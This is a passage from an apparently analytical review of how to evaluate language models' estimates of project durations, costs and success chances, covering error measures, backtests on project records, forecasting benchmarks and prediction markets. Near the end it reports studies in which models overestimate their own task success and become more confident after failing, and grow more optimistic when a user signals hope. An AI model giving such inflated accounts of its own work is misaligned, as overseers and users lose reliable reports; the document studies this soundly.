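Software researchers used MMRE for many years before finding this out. In *A simulation study of the model evaluation criterion MMRE*, Foss, Stensrud and colleagues (2003) simulated competing prediction models and found that MMRE does not always select the best one, which cast "some doubt" on earlier comparisons. The 2002 working paper of the same title was much blunter, calling the conclusions of the past 15 to 25 years unreliable and saying they might have misled the whole discipline. In *Evaluating Prediction Systems in Software Project Estimation*, Shepperd and MacDonell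 (2012) reanalysed a 1997 comparison on 18 telecoms projects and found that MMRE had favoured the wrong method, with a test on the plain errors reversing the ranking.

Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Liestøl (2022) partly defend MMRE in *When should we (not) use the mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE)*. They show that if actual effort is roughly lognormal, MMRE is a proper measure for estimates of the most likely value (the mode), though not for estimates of the mean or median. MMRE divides each error by the actual effort, which gives more weight to short outcomes, and with a lognormal distribution this lowers the best estimate from the median to exactly the mode. This is a special case, because the mode has no matching error measure in general. The defence doesn't apply when an evaluator asks for a median, as the wording recommended above does.

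The measure is still common. *Agile Software Effort Estimation using Regression Techniques* (2025) lists it among its evaluation criteria. *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* (Tofallis, 2015) cites surveys in which its percentage form is the most widely used measure of forecast accuracy in businesses.

Measures that keep the sign of the error have the same problem. In *Measurement of Software Development Effort Estimation Bias*, Jørgensen examines the average of (actual − estimate) / actual, a common measure of overruns. He simulates a project with a lognormal effort distribution whose median is 209 hours and whose mean is 236. An estimator who gives the exact median appears to overestimate by 14%, and one who gives the exact mean appears to overestimate by 28%. The estimate that looks unbiased is about 185 hours, which the project would exceed roughly 60%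 of the time. An evaluator who used this measure on a language model's plans could therefore miss substantial optimism.

Dividing by the estimate works for signed errors if the estimates are means, but for unsigned errors it favours overestimates instead of underestimates. If the actual duration is 10 weeks, the 5-week estimate now has an error of 1.0 and the 20-week estimate 0.5, so a prompt that inflates every duration has an advantage. Tofallis and Jørgensen both suggest using the logarithm of the ratio of estimated to actual duration, which treats half and double as equally wrong. The median ratio of actual to estimated duration, recommended above, shares this property.

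### Fewer signs of bias, larger errors

An evaluator who has no outcomes may look for known signs of bias, such as an answer that changes with the wording of the question. A method can reduce these signs and still make the estimates less accurate. In the single-author preprint *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave four models probability problems with known correct answers. When the models gave five weighted estimates instead of one direct answer, the gap between positively and negatively worded versions of the same problem fell from 9.2 to 4.0 percentage points. But on a separate set of problems, which required updating a probability on new evidence, the average error rose from 5.1 to 10.5 points.

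In another of Jhang's experiments, models often answered by repeating a percentage from the problem text, which looks like a failure to think the problem through. They did this in 31% of cases when answering on a scale from 0 to 100, and in under 1% on a scale from 0 to 13. But on the same problems, the average error was 6.8 points higher with the smaller scale. Jhang notes that the smaller scale may simply have made the copied numbers harder to write down. The problems were short puzzles and the result needs replication, but someone who counted only copied numbers would have chosen the smaller scale despite its larger errors.

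### A constant correction as the control

Kaddour and colleagues' recalibration test suggests a control for any study of debiasing. Before crediting a prompt with an improvement, the evaluator applies a constant correction to the estimates made without the prompt and checks whether that works as well. This means subtracting the same number of points from each probability, or multiplying each duration or cost by the same factor.

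Similar controls exist elsewhere. Shepperd and MacDonell ask whether a prediction method beats random guessing, which assigns each project the actual figure of another project picked at random. When they reanalysed a published comparison on 16 projects, to which Shepperd had contributed, both methods did worse than guessing, with mean errors of 332 and 292 against 283. The original debate about which method was better was therefore irrelevant. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) uses a control closer to the one debiasing needs. It tests ways of modifying a model to improve its stated confidence, and compares the modified model with the original after applying the same type of recalibration to both.

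The published averages from the bug-finding experiment are enough to calculate a constant correction, using the earlier formula for a uniform shift. The second column of scores below lowers every ordinary review by the average drop that the bug-finding prompt produced. The last column lowers the ordinary reviews by their full optimism instead.

| Model | Ordinary review | Ordinary review, same average drop | Bug-finding review | Ordinary review, all optimism removed |
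|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

For GPT and Gemini, subtracting a constant from the original estimates reproduces almost all of the gain in the Brier score. This is surprising for Gemini, because its AUROC had improved. Its new estimates separated successes from failures a little better, but they also varied more among tasks with the same outcome, and the two effects cancelled out. Only Claude's bug-finding reviews did visibly better than equally pessimistic ordinary reviews. The difference was about 0.02, which may be luck with only 27 successes.

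The last column has better scores than the bug-finding prompt for all three models, but the comparison is unfair because the last column uses the success rates of the same tasks it is scored on. A proper test would estimate the constant on one set of plans and apply it to another. It should also correct the debiased estimates this way, since a method that adds signal may still leave the average too high or too low. When both sets of reviews are corrected in hindsight, the bug-finding scores become 0.24, 0.35 and 0.22, so the differences from the last column are again close to zero for GPT and Gemini and about 0.02 for Claude.

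Subtracting a constant is also the weakest version of the control. A forecaster who gave every task the model's overall success rate would have scored 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, better than anything in the table. The differences between estimates carried so little information that they made the scores worse. Platt scaling can correct for this because it also pulls the estimates closer together, so an evaluator with enough outcomes should use it, or a similar method, as a second and harder comparison. Recalibration that keeps the plans in the same order can't make the estimates better at separating plans that succeed from plans that fail, which is why it improved the scores so little on the Manifold markets about personal goals.

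For durations, suppose the median earlier project took 1.25 times as long as the model's plain estimate. The constant correction then multiplies every plan's estimate by 1.25, so the hairdressers' twelve weeks become fifteen. An outside-view prompt has to come closer to the actual durations than these corrected figures do, not just closer than the original estimates.

Without outcomes, the evaluator can't estimate the right constant to subtract from the original estimates, but can still subtract enough to match the average of the debiased ones. If an outside-view prompt lowers the mean probability from 80% to 60%, the control is the original set with 20 percentage points taken off each estimate. An expert panel, or another proxy, then scores the original, debiased and uniformly lowered sets. If the panel prefers the debiased estimates to the originals but can't separate them from the uniformly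 lowered ones, it has only shown a preference for lower numbers.

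## Records of past projects

Of the five proxies, a finished project comes closest to the missing outcome, because people carried out a real plan and wrote down how long it took. The evaluator asks the model about the old project as if it were about to start, and compares the answer with the record. This is a backtest. For a duration, it has five steps:

1. Choose a project with a known result, such as a salon-booking system that a small firm began in March 2019 and launched after 21 weeks.
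2. Gather what the planners knew on the day they made the plan, and remove anything written later.
3. Give the model this material and the date, and ask for the median duration.
4. Divide the recorded duration by the model's answer, which gives a ratio of 1.5 if the model says 14 weeks.
5. Repeat this for many projects, with and without the debiasing prompt, and compare the median ratios.

The same numbers also reveal whether the model gave longer estimates to the projects that took longer.

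Information from after the planning stage is hard to remove from project records because it is easy to overlook. Carpenter, Wu and Eisty (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Predicting Cost and Duration*, trained GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on descriptions of software projects that included the maximum team size. A firm that plans for three people and ends up with nine may not know the maximum until near the end, and the increase suggests an overrun. Removing all such information is still not enough if the model learned during training how a famous project ended.

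A usable record needs a dated description of the project, the planners' first estimate rather than one revised midway, the scope at the start and end, and the actual duration and cost in the same units as the estimate. Datasets also need to include cancelled projects, and few meet all these requirements.

### What the datasets contain

One of the most complete records comes from Software in Partnership (SiP), a small company that wrote insurance systems. Jones and Cullum (2019), in *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset*, describe 10,266 tasks that 22 of its developers estimated between 2004 and 2014. Once a client approved a task, the company's software locked the estimate, and developers then entered the hours they worked. Each task has a one-line summary, a status and, added later, the dates of the estimate, the start and the completion. Anyone can download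 the data. But many of the tasks took only an hour or two, so they are of little use for judging plans for a twelve-week launch.

*The CESAW dataset* (Jones and Nichols, 2021) analyses a larger set, which records when developers started, stopped and took breaks. *JOSSE* (Alhamed and Storer, 2022) presents a freely downloadable dataset of tasks from open-source projects, with the actual effort for every task but an expert's estimate for only 19%.

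| Dataset | Size | Estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiP | 10,266 tasks | Hours | Hours worked |
| CESAW | 61,817 tasks in 45 projects | Effort | Start and end times, interruptions |
| JOSSE | Tasks from Apache, JBoss and Spring | Expert estimate for 19% | Effort for all |

Records of whole projects are less complete. The International Software Benchmarking Standards Group (ISBSG) collects data on completed software projects. Carpenter and colleagues used an older edition of this data because they couldn't afford the current one. The older edition has 7,518 projects and 264 fields, but only 35 projects had all ten of the fields that seemed useful for an early estimate filled in.

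Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2013), found that planners had underestimated the cost of nine in ten transport projects, in data from 20 countries. They attribute this to strategic misrepresentation, not honest error. If they are right, the first estimate in such a record is partly meant to win support for the project, and a model can be more accurate than that estimate without being more accurate than anyone's real forecast.

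Flyvbjerg's cost research has critics, and *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021) cites a 2019 reply by him and twelve co-authors with "De-bunking 'Fake News'" in its title. The size of an overrun depends on which estimate it is measured from. If a government approves a tunnel at $400 million, signs contracts for $550 million and pays $600 million, the overrun is 50% measured from the approval and 9% measured from the contracts. An evaluator who gives the model the approval documents has to measure the overrun from the approval figure.

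Aid agencies keep records of benefits as well as costs. The World Bank writes separate documents when it approves a project and when it reviews the result, so an evaluator can show the model the approval document and hold back the review. *Does Planning Quality Matter?* (Kuckreja, 2026) links the text of planning documents for 1,110 South Asian projects to their final ratings. *Volume, Risk, Complexity* (Eilers, Kluve and colleagues, 2023) compiles 5,608 success ratings from similar records at KfW, a German development bank.

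The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group, which checks the reports that project staff write, defines the outcome rating as the extent to which a project efficiently achieved its relevant objectives, or was expected to. A project with modest objectives can therefore be rated highly without being what most readers would call a success. *Minding the Gap* (2023), a World Bank working paper, found that donors' ratings gave limited information about what projects contributed to development. A summary by MIT GOV/LAB, a research group, adds that the ratings were related to only one of the outcomes studied, fiscal management, and that large projects were especially likely to have ratings that didn't match their results.

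The ratings are also mostly good. In the 2022 financial year, the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group reported that 83% of projects were moderately satisfactory or better. Giving every project an 83% chance of such a rating would have earned a Brier score of 0.14 without distinguishing stronger projects from weaker ones. A model with overly optimistic forecasts could look realistic on these records simply because the raters were lenient.

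Crowdfunding sites provide a dated pitch and a promised delivery month. The actual delivery date is harder to find, since an evaluator usually has to infer it from the creator's updates and the backers' complaints, and a creator who gives up may stop posting.

### Story points are estimates, not outcomes

Software teams often estimate how much effort a task will need in story points, which have no unit. Developers commonly agree on them before the work begins, in a planning session called Planning Poker (*Agile Story-Point Estimation*, 2026). Jones notes in *Some information on story point estimates for 16 projects* (2024) that tasks with story points often have no record of how long the work took.

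*Agile Story Point Estimation with Large Language Models* (Shetty, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) calls the developers' story points the "ground truth". It uses an existing collection of tasks from 16 open-source projects. According to *Agile Effort Estimation* (2022), the collection contains 23,313 tasks, after its creators removed those with a point value of zero or less, or more than 100.

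Four language models read the title and description of each test item and predicted its points. Averaged over the projects, the correlation between the predictions and the developers' points was 0.38 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 0.37 for Kimi K2, 0.25 for GPT-5 Nano and 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A conventional regression model trained on 80% of the data reached 0.32. When Shetty and colleagues added five examples from the same project, chosen to cover its whole range of points, DeepSeek's correlation rose to 0.45.

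These results show that models can predict a team's estimates, which may save the team a meeting, but they don't show that the model's or the team's estimates are right. Suppose a team gives two tasks 5 points each, but one takes 10 hours and the other takes 60 because nobody thought of the old customer data. A model that accounts for the data and answers 5 and 20 would score worse than one that answers 5 and 5, even though its estimates better reflect the hours worked. DeepSeek may likewise have learned from the five examples to overlook the same kinds of work as the team, as well as how to use the team's scale.

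Developers' story points are a misleading label for a study of debiasing. If the developers are optimistic, a prompt that removes the optimism will reduce agreement with their story points, so the evaluator will reject a prompt that works.

### Model estimates against recorded hours

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) mainly aimed to estimate how much time people save by using Claude, which required Claude to judge how long a professional would need for each task. To check such judgements, Anthropic took 1,000 open-source software tasks from JIRA, a program for tracking work, that had both a developer's estimate and a recorded working time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw only each task's title and description, and had to reply with a number of hours.

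| Estimates by | Rank correlation with recorded time | Correlation of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ten solved examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The rank correlation is 1 if the estimates put the tasks in the right order. By that measure Claude did nearly as well as the developers, who knew the code and had seen how long similar tasks took. Rewording the question had little effect in a separate test on Claude conversations. Estimates from different wordings had log correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 and matched each other far better than they matched the actual times.

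Neither correlation can detect optimism, because both would have stayed the same if Claude had halved every estimate. Anthropic does report that Claude tended to overestimate overall, and that it overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. The overall tendency agrees with Garikaparthi's finding that models overestimate their own run times.

Even a well-calibrated forecaster with limited information will, on average, underestimate the tasks that took longest, because many of them ran into unexpected trouble. To look for bias, the evaluator should instead group tasks by their estimates and check, for example, how long the tasks estimated at ten hours actually took.

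Jones and Cullum grouped the SiP tasks by estimated duration. Tasks the developers estimated at one hour took a mean of 1.36 hours and a median of exactly one hour, so the estimates were accurate as medians but too low as means. Tasks estimated at 100 hours took 63 hours on average. Cullum, who ran the company, says it added 5–20% to its estimates after learning how clients reacted to late work. A model that copied these developers' estimates would be pessimistic about large tasks.

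The ten solved examples in Anthropic's test give Claude a small reference class, so they are the closest thing in the test to a debiasing method. They slightly improved the correlation of logarithms but made the ranking worse. We can't tell whether they reduced any bias without the signed errors for each version.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had a model read transcripts of its staff working with coding agents and estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) reports a log correlation of 0.83 between the model's estimates and 34 estimates by the staff. METR used staff estimates because nobody had done the work without AI, and it describes this validation as limited. The correlation is higher than Claude's 0.46, but this doesn't show that METR's model is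 better at predicting time, because the model was compared only with estimates and saw the whole transcript, while Claude saw only a ticket.

Carpenter and colleagues did use the recorded effort. The GPT-3.5 model they trained was off by an average of 2,398 hours on ISBSG projects, compared with 2,311 for the best conventional method. They describe their figure as 3.7% lower, but it is higher. The model beat four of the five other methods they list. They report only the size of the errors, not their direction, so we don't know whether its estimates were optimistic. Training a model on recorded results also differs from changing a prompt.

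Research trials provide a nearly ideal record of a plan's benefits. Economists often register a trial before they have results, which leaves a dated description of their plans. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) gave such plans to language models and found that they could forecast the size of the effects. It also describes a useful control, which predicts each paper's effects from the average of the other papers in the same period. Half of those predictions fall within 0.082 standard deviations of the result. A model's forecasts need to be more accurate than the control's to count as knowledge of the particular trial.

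### Cancelled and unfinished projects

A database of completed projects leaves out abandoned ones. In Kahneman's curriculum story, about 40% of similar teams gave up. A model that gives every such team a 60% chance of finishing would be well calibrated. But if the database contains only finished curricula, that model looks 40 percentage points too pessimistic, and a model that always predicts 100% gets a perfect Brier score. This survivorship bias penalises the caution that a debiasing prompt is meant to produce.

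Including cancelled projects helps only if the evaluator knows what "cancelled" means. The SiP data had 166 cancelled tasks. Some of these may have been placeholders for large requests that the company later replaced with smaller, better-defined tasks, in which case the work went ahead under other names.

If the evaluator drops unfinished projects, quick ones will be overrepresented, because among projects that started at the same time, the quick ones finish first. When Software in Partnership's records ended, 1,848 of the 10,266 tasks were still in development, though the true number may be lower because developers often didn't bother to move completed work to the final status. We know that a project still running after 14 weeks will take more than 14 weeks, but not how much more. Statisticians call such a duration censored.

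Suppose eight similar app projects began on different dates. Four finished, after 8, 10, 12 and 16 weeks. The other four are still running after 9, 11, 14 and 20 weeks. The median of the finished ones is 11 weeks. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, keeps each unfinished project in the count for as long as anyone has observed it. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, works through the finishing times in order:

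| Week | Projects observed up to this week | Share still unfinished afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7/8 = 0.88 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.88 × 5/6 = 0.73 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.73 × 3/4 = 0.55 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.55 × 1/2 = 0.27 |

At week 10, for example, one project has already finished and another has been running for only 9 weeks, which leaves six projects to count. One of the six finishes that week, so the estimated share still unfinished falls by a sixth. That share first drops below half at week 16, so the estimated median is 16 weeks. A model's answer of 12 weeks looks slightly pessimistic compared with the finished projects alone, but clearly optimistic compared with this estimate.

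The method assumes that the unfinished projects would go on to finish at the same rate as the others. That is reasonable if they are unfinished only because they started later. It is wrong for cancelled projects, which will never finish, so the evaluator should count those as unfinished until the records end. With enough old data, a simpler remedy is to use only projects that began at least, say, three years before the records end, and to count any that took longer as "more than three years".

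### Scope changes and self-fulfilling estimates

The finished project may differ from the one the planners estimated. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2013) describes a project with a world-record cost overrun of 1,400%, even though the builders delivered a scaled-down version of the design. The original design would presumably have cost even more. In other projects, the client adds features halfway through, which can make a fair estimate look optimistic.

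To correct for this, an evaluator needs the history of the project's description. *An Alternative Issue Tracking Dataset of Public Jira Repositories* (2022) covers 1,822 projects under an open licence and includes the changes to each task, including 10.5 million for the Apache projects. These records could help an evaluator recover the original wording and see what the team later added or removed. Excluding every project whose scope changed would bring back survivorship bias, since projects in trouble are probably the most likely to change scope.

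A recorded estimate can also affect the hours recorded beside it. In four of the first five rows of the SiP data, the recorded hours equal the estimate, including one task of 0.7 hours. Five rows prove little, but developers knew the estimate when they entered their hours at the end of the day, and they had to account for seven hours. Cullum says that a developer who procrastinates to use up a generous estimate makes it "accurate" at the client's expense. He also says the team sometimes caught up on late tasks by taking work home. If they didn't log those hours, a low estimate would look accurate too.

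Both habits pull the recorded result towards the human estimate. Anthropic's developers may have benefited from this, because their estimates were on the tickets while the work went on. Claude's estimates were made years later and could not have influenced anyone. The gap between 0.50 and 0.44 may therefore overstate how much better the developers were at forecasting. This matters less when comparing two prompts on the same model, unless one prompt makes the model estimate more like the original planner.

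### The plan people followed and the plan the model would write

Even a perfect record contains only the result of the plan that people followed, but we want to check estimates for plans that the model writes. The firm in the opening example took 21 weeks with its own design, staff and order of work. A model might have planned a simpler system, and nobody knows how long that would have taken.

The same gap exists within a single forecast. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated that the campaign group ControlAI had a 39% chance of reaching its target for parliamentary supporters with no extra money, 54% with $250,000 and 70% with $1 million. ControlAI will end up with only one amount of funding, so at most one of these estimates can ever be compared with an outcome.

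Old records also differ from a model's plans because the SiP developers wrote their code without coding agents, while a plan written today may give an agent much of the programming. An estimate that looks too low beside a 2010 record could therefore be fair for the new plan. In *Project implementation time savings using coding agents* (2026), Jones uses past records of safety-critical software to examine how far coding agents would reduce the total cost. In a backtest, the evaluator should state the date and the tools available at the time.

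A backtest can still show whether the model knows how projects of a given kind turn out, which is separate from knowing how to plan them. Geli, Kraay and Nobakht, in *Predicting World Bank Project Outcome Ratings*, found that statistical models predicted the final ratings better than the Bank's staff did while running the projects. An outside-view prompt asks a language model for this kind of knowledge. If the prompt makes the model's estimates less accurate on hundreds of recorded projects, there is little reason to trust the prompt on new ones.

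Accurate predictions about past projects are weaker evidence, because a model could be realistic about other people's plans and optimistic about its own. In a backtest, the model judges someone else's plan, as did the observers in Buehler's study, who predicted later completion times than the students doing the work.

An evaluator can use the record of a past project to test whether a model is more optimistic about its own plans. The evaluator gives the model only the requirements from a firm's 2019 project and asks for a plan with an estimate. Suppose the model estimates 12 weeks for its own plan and, in a separate conversation, 20 weeks for the firm's plan. The project's recorded time of 21 weeks supports the 20-week estimate but can't be used to check the 12-week one, because the model's plan may really be faster. The evaluator can then present the model's plan as the firm's in a third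 conversation. If the estimate rises to 17 weeks, five weeks of the eight-week gap come from who the model thinks wrote the plan, and the other three come from the plan's content.

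## Calibration on resolved forecasting questions

Good project records are scarce, but resolved forecasting questions are plentiful. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* takes its 3,000 questions from more than 600,000 resolved markets on Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on events. An evaluator can put a few hundred such questions to a model, with and without an outside-view prompt, and compare the Brier scores the same day. Applying the result to plans requires an argument:

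1. Scores on resolved questions measure how well a model turns public information into probabilities.
2. A model uses the same ability when it estimates a plan's duration, cost or chance of success.
3. No further bias enters when the model writes the plan itself or helps someone who wants it to succeed.
4. So a model or prompt that does well on resolved questions will also produce realistic plan estimates.

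### How well models forecast now

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, which covered models run as late as October 2025, put the superforecasters 0.017 Brier points ahead, or about a year of AI progress. By July 2026 the gap had almost gone. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and the leading system, from the company Cassi AI (p = 0.41), or entries from xAI and Google DeepMind (p = 0.14 to 0.16). These results don't establish that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate. The comparison also relies on a statistical extrapolation, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions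 in 2024.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) objected in the spring that superforecasters were still well ahead of the best AI on questions from prediction markets, with a Brier score of about 0.039 against 0.059. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in this comparison. By July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on those questions too.

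Models have also done well in live tournaments, where nobody knows the answers yet. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, but the winning AI's developer had spent less than 150 hours on it. Betting markets have been harder to beat. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding and Guo (2026) had four leading models predict all 104 matches, and none matched the Brier score of the bookmakers' odds.

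### What the scores measure

Few of these questions resemble a plan. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, reproduce a breakdown of 6,402 ForecastBench questions by subject:

| Subject | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Security and defence | 3,353 | 52% |
| Economics and business | 899 | 14% |
| Sports | 688 | 11% |
| Politics and governance | 335 | 5% |
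| Health and biology | 297 | 5% |
| Science and technology | 259 | 4% |
| Other | 571 | 9% |

Almost all the security questions come from one database of armed conflicts and follow a few templates, such as whether violence in a region will increase. More than half of the business questions come from Yahoo Finance. A sample of ForecastBench questions in the study by Schoenegger and colleagues includes one on whether a French airport would be warmer on 15 December than a week earlier, and one on whether four SpaceX Starship launches would reach space in 2024. The Starship question is the closest to a plan estimate, because it is about whether an organisation will do what it intends by a certain date.

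A model can also score well on market questions by repeating the market's price. *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench's market questions, calculates the score a forecaster would get by submitting the price it was shown. It uses the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, so that always answering 50% scores 50%. Copying the price scores 70.93%. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than that, and none did significantly better after correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system beat the copier by 5.67 points and the superforecasters beat it by 4.67, but both leads are significant only without the correction. A prompt that made a model stay closer to the market price would raise its benchmark score without helping it estimate the launch date of the hairdressers' app, which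 has no market price.

The mix of questions also affects the average score. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions about rare events, each with a 5% chance, and 50 about events with a 50% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the others scores 0.125. A forecaster who knows nothing about the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the 50% questions scores about 0.10, which is better. An evaluator who ranks debiasing prompts by their average score on such a set therefore mostly ranks them by their performance on the 50% questions.

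A model can be optimistic and still perfectly calibrated, because YES on a forecasting question can be good news, bad news or neither. Suppose a model gives 60% to each of 100 questions. For 50 of them, YES means a success, such as a launch on schedule, and 25 of those resolve YES. For the other 50, YES means a setback, such as a bankruptcy, and 35 of those resolve YES. In total, 60 of the 100 resolve YES, exactly as the model forecast, yet it overestimates the successes by 10 percentage points and underestimates the setbacks by 10. This bias raises the Brier score only slightly, from 0.23 to 0.24. To measure optimism, an evaluator has to label each question by which answer is favourable, and to whom, before computing the signed error.

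### From public events to a private plan

The chance that an app launches in twelve weeks usually depends on the company following the plan, so estimating it is a conditional forecast, which models may be worse at. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test from about a year earlier in which the institute behind ForecastBench found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new benchmark, but they wouldn't guess whether models now do better than an average smart person.

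Choosing between plans is harder still, because it requires a causal forecast. Companies that drop online payments may launch later than others, for example, because they were already in trouble. A founder needs to know whether dropping payments would bring their own launch forward. The institute is testing such forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which nobody can do with a company.

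Models also owe much of their forecasting success to research that can't be done for a private plan. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, attributes their main advantage to speed, because a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one Metaculus Cup question, Preseen's system read Amharic election results in official documents from Ethiopia. A model couldn't look up how often the hairdressers' developer has missed a deadline, because no document on the web records it.

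Time horizons also differ. The Metaculus Cup lasts four months, while the app's customer count will be known about six months after the plan, and many business plans cover years. Forecasters usually do best by starting from past frequencies and adjusting slightly, but Astral Codex Ten notes that this method has repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. A plan that leaves the programming to AI agents depends on that progress, so frequencies from older projects may make its estimates too pessimistic.

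### Markets on people's own goals

The closest direct test of whether good forecasts of public events carry over to plans comes from human crowds. Chen and colleagues compared the 6,150 personal markets described earlier, from 1,660 Manifold users, with 6,272 markets that other users created about outside events. They rebuilt each market's price history from its orders and compared the final price with the outcome.

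The personal markets had an average final price of 49.4% and resolved YES 45.0% of the time, the gap of 4.4 percentage points reported earlier, compared with 0.9 for outside events. Most of the excess came from uncertain cases. When the final price was between 20% and 80%, the gap was 9.4 points for personal markets and 1.2 for outside events. Personal markets priced at 50% resolved YES about 39% of the time.

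Chen and colleagues found that personal markets were 2.2 points more optimistic than other markets at the same price, after adjusting for size, duration and year. The adjustment for size matters because personal markets have fewer traders and less money in them, which might otherwise explain the difference. The gap was 1.9 points when they compared markets by the same creators, so the kind of person who posts personal goals doesn't fully explain it.

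Nearly all markets opened at the default price of 50%, and the excess optimism appeared as people traded. During the first day, human observers lowered the prices of outside events by 4.5 points on average, towards the rate at which such events happen. They lowered the prices of people's goals by only 0.8 points, although fewer than half of those goals succeeded. Much of the later correction came from the people who had set the goals. Their orders accounted for 38% of the overall movement towards the outcome, compared with 9% for the creators of markets on outside events.

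Using the decomposition of the Brier score from earlier, Chen and colleagues also measured how much of the inaccuracy came from optimism:

| | Personal markets | Outside events |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.105 | 0.049 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.146 | 0.195 |
| Uncertainty | 0.247 | 0.243 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from resolution, which recalibration can't improve. Recalibration fitted to markets that resolved before 2025 lowered the Brier score on later personal markets only from 0.141 to 0.139. This is the 1.5% gain mentioned earlier, and its 95% interval includes zero.

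The study gives a reason to be cautious about the second premise for models, because a forecaster can be well calibrated on public events and too hopeful about people's goals. It doesn't establish that language models share this pattern, and some of its evidence is weaker than the headline gap. The markets use play money, and Chen and colleagues did not preregister their analyses. They also found no detectable difference, among the 8,611 observers who bought in both kinds of market, in how well the same person's purchases paid off at the same price. The study therefore can't show that individual traders were more hopeful about goals than about events.

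Whether models would make the same error depends partly on why the crowd made it. Traders may have wanted the person to succeed. This is consistent with the nearly accurate prices (a gap of 0.5 points) in the 294 markets that named something the person wouldn't want, such as a relapse or an illness. Or traders may have had no information except the stated goal. Those who had dealt with the person before did no better than strangers, which suggests that friendship wasn't the main cause, but the data can't settle the matter. A model that receives a founder's plan and no record of the founder's earlier projects lacks the same information as the strangers on Manifold.

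Researchers could test a model on the same markets by giving it questions about personal goals and outside events that opened after its knowledge cutoff, then comparing the two gaps. A useful debiasing prompt would shrink the gap on personal goals without pushing forecasts of outside events too low. It would also lower forecasts more for the goals people missed than for the goals they met.

### When the model writes or supports the plan

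A model could estimate other people's chances of reaching their goals without bias and still be too optimistic about its own work. In the bug-finding experiment, Google's Gemini 3 Pro predicted that it would complete almost every programming task but failed most of them. A few months later, an entry from Google DeepMind was statistically tied with superforecasters on ForecastBench. The two systems aren't the same, and ForecastBench entries may use extra tools and training, so the contrast is only suggestive. But good scores on forecasting world events probably don't rule out overoptimism about a model's own work.

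Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes an experiment, published in *Memory & Cognition* in 2025, in which Trent Cash, Danny Oppenheimer and colleagues asked people and four chatbots to answer trivia questions, predict American football games and Academy Awards, and identify hand-drawn sketches. Both groups estimated their own scores before and after each task. People and chatbots both tended to overestimate their scores beforehand. Afterwards, people lowered their estimates, while the chatbots, if anything, tended to become more confident. In the sketch game, Gemini predicted that it would identify 10.03 of 20 drawings, identified 0.93, and then estimated that it had identified 14.40.

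A model can give fair probabilities for individual football games and still be overconfident about how many it will predict correctly. For example, it might give the favourite a 60% chance in each of 20 games, which implies 12 correct predictions, but claim that it will get 18 right. Scoring only the 60% figures would miss this overconfidence. The results come from several generations of chatbots over two years, all now old, and the sketch game tests image recognition, so the sizes of the errors are weak evidence about current models' plans.

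The World Cup experiment shows a similar separation in newer models: agents with almost the same forecasts judged themselves very differently. The four agents chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches. When they reviewed their wrong picks, they reported having made an error in 36% to 86% of cases, depending on the agent. Ding and Guo also gave the agents virtual money to bet. The agents' returns ranged from −18% to +10%, though luck could account for much of that over 104 matches.

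Helping a user may add another bias. In the earlier study of eight models, biased messages from the user strengthened the planning fallacy in several of them. Benchmark questions usually don't come from a hopeful user, but an evaluator could test for this bias by asking the same resolved question twice, once neutrally and once with a sentence such as "I have put my savings into this". That sentence carries no relevant information, so if the model assigns success a higher probability when it is included, the third premise fails for that model.

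### Debiasing prompts on resolved questions

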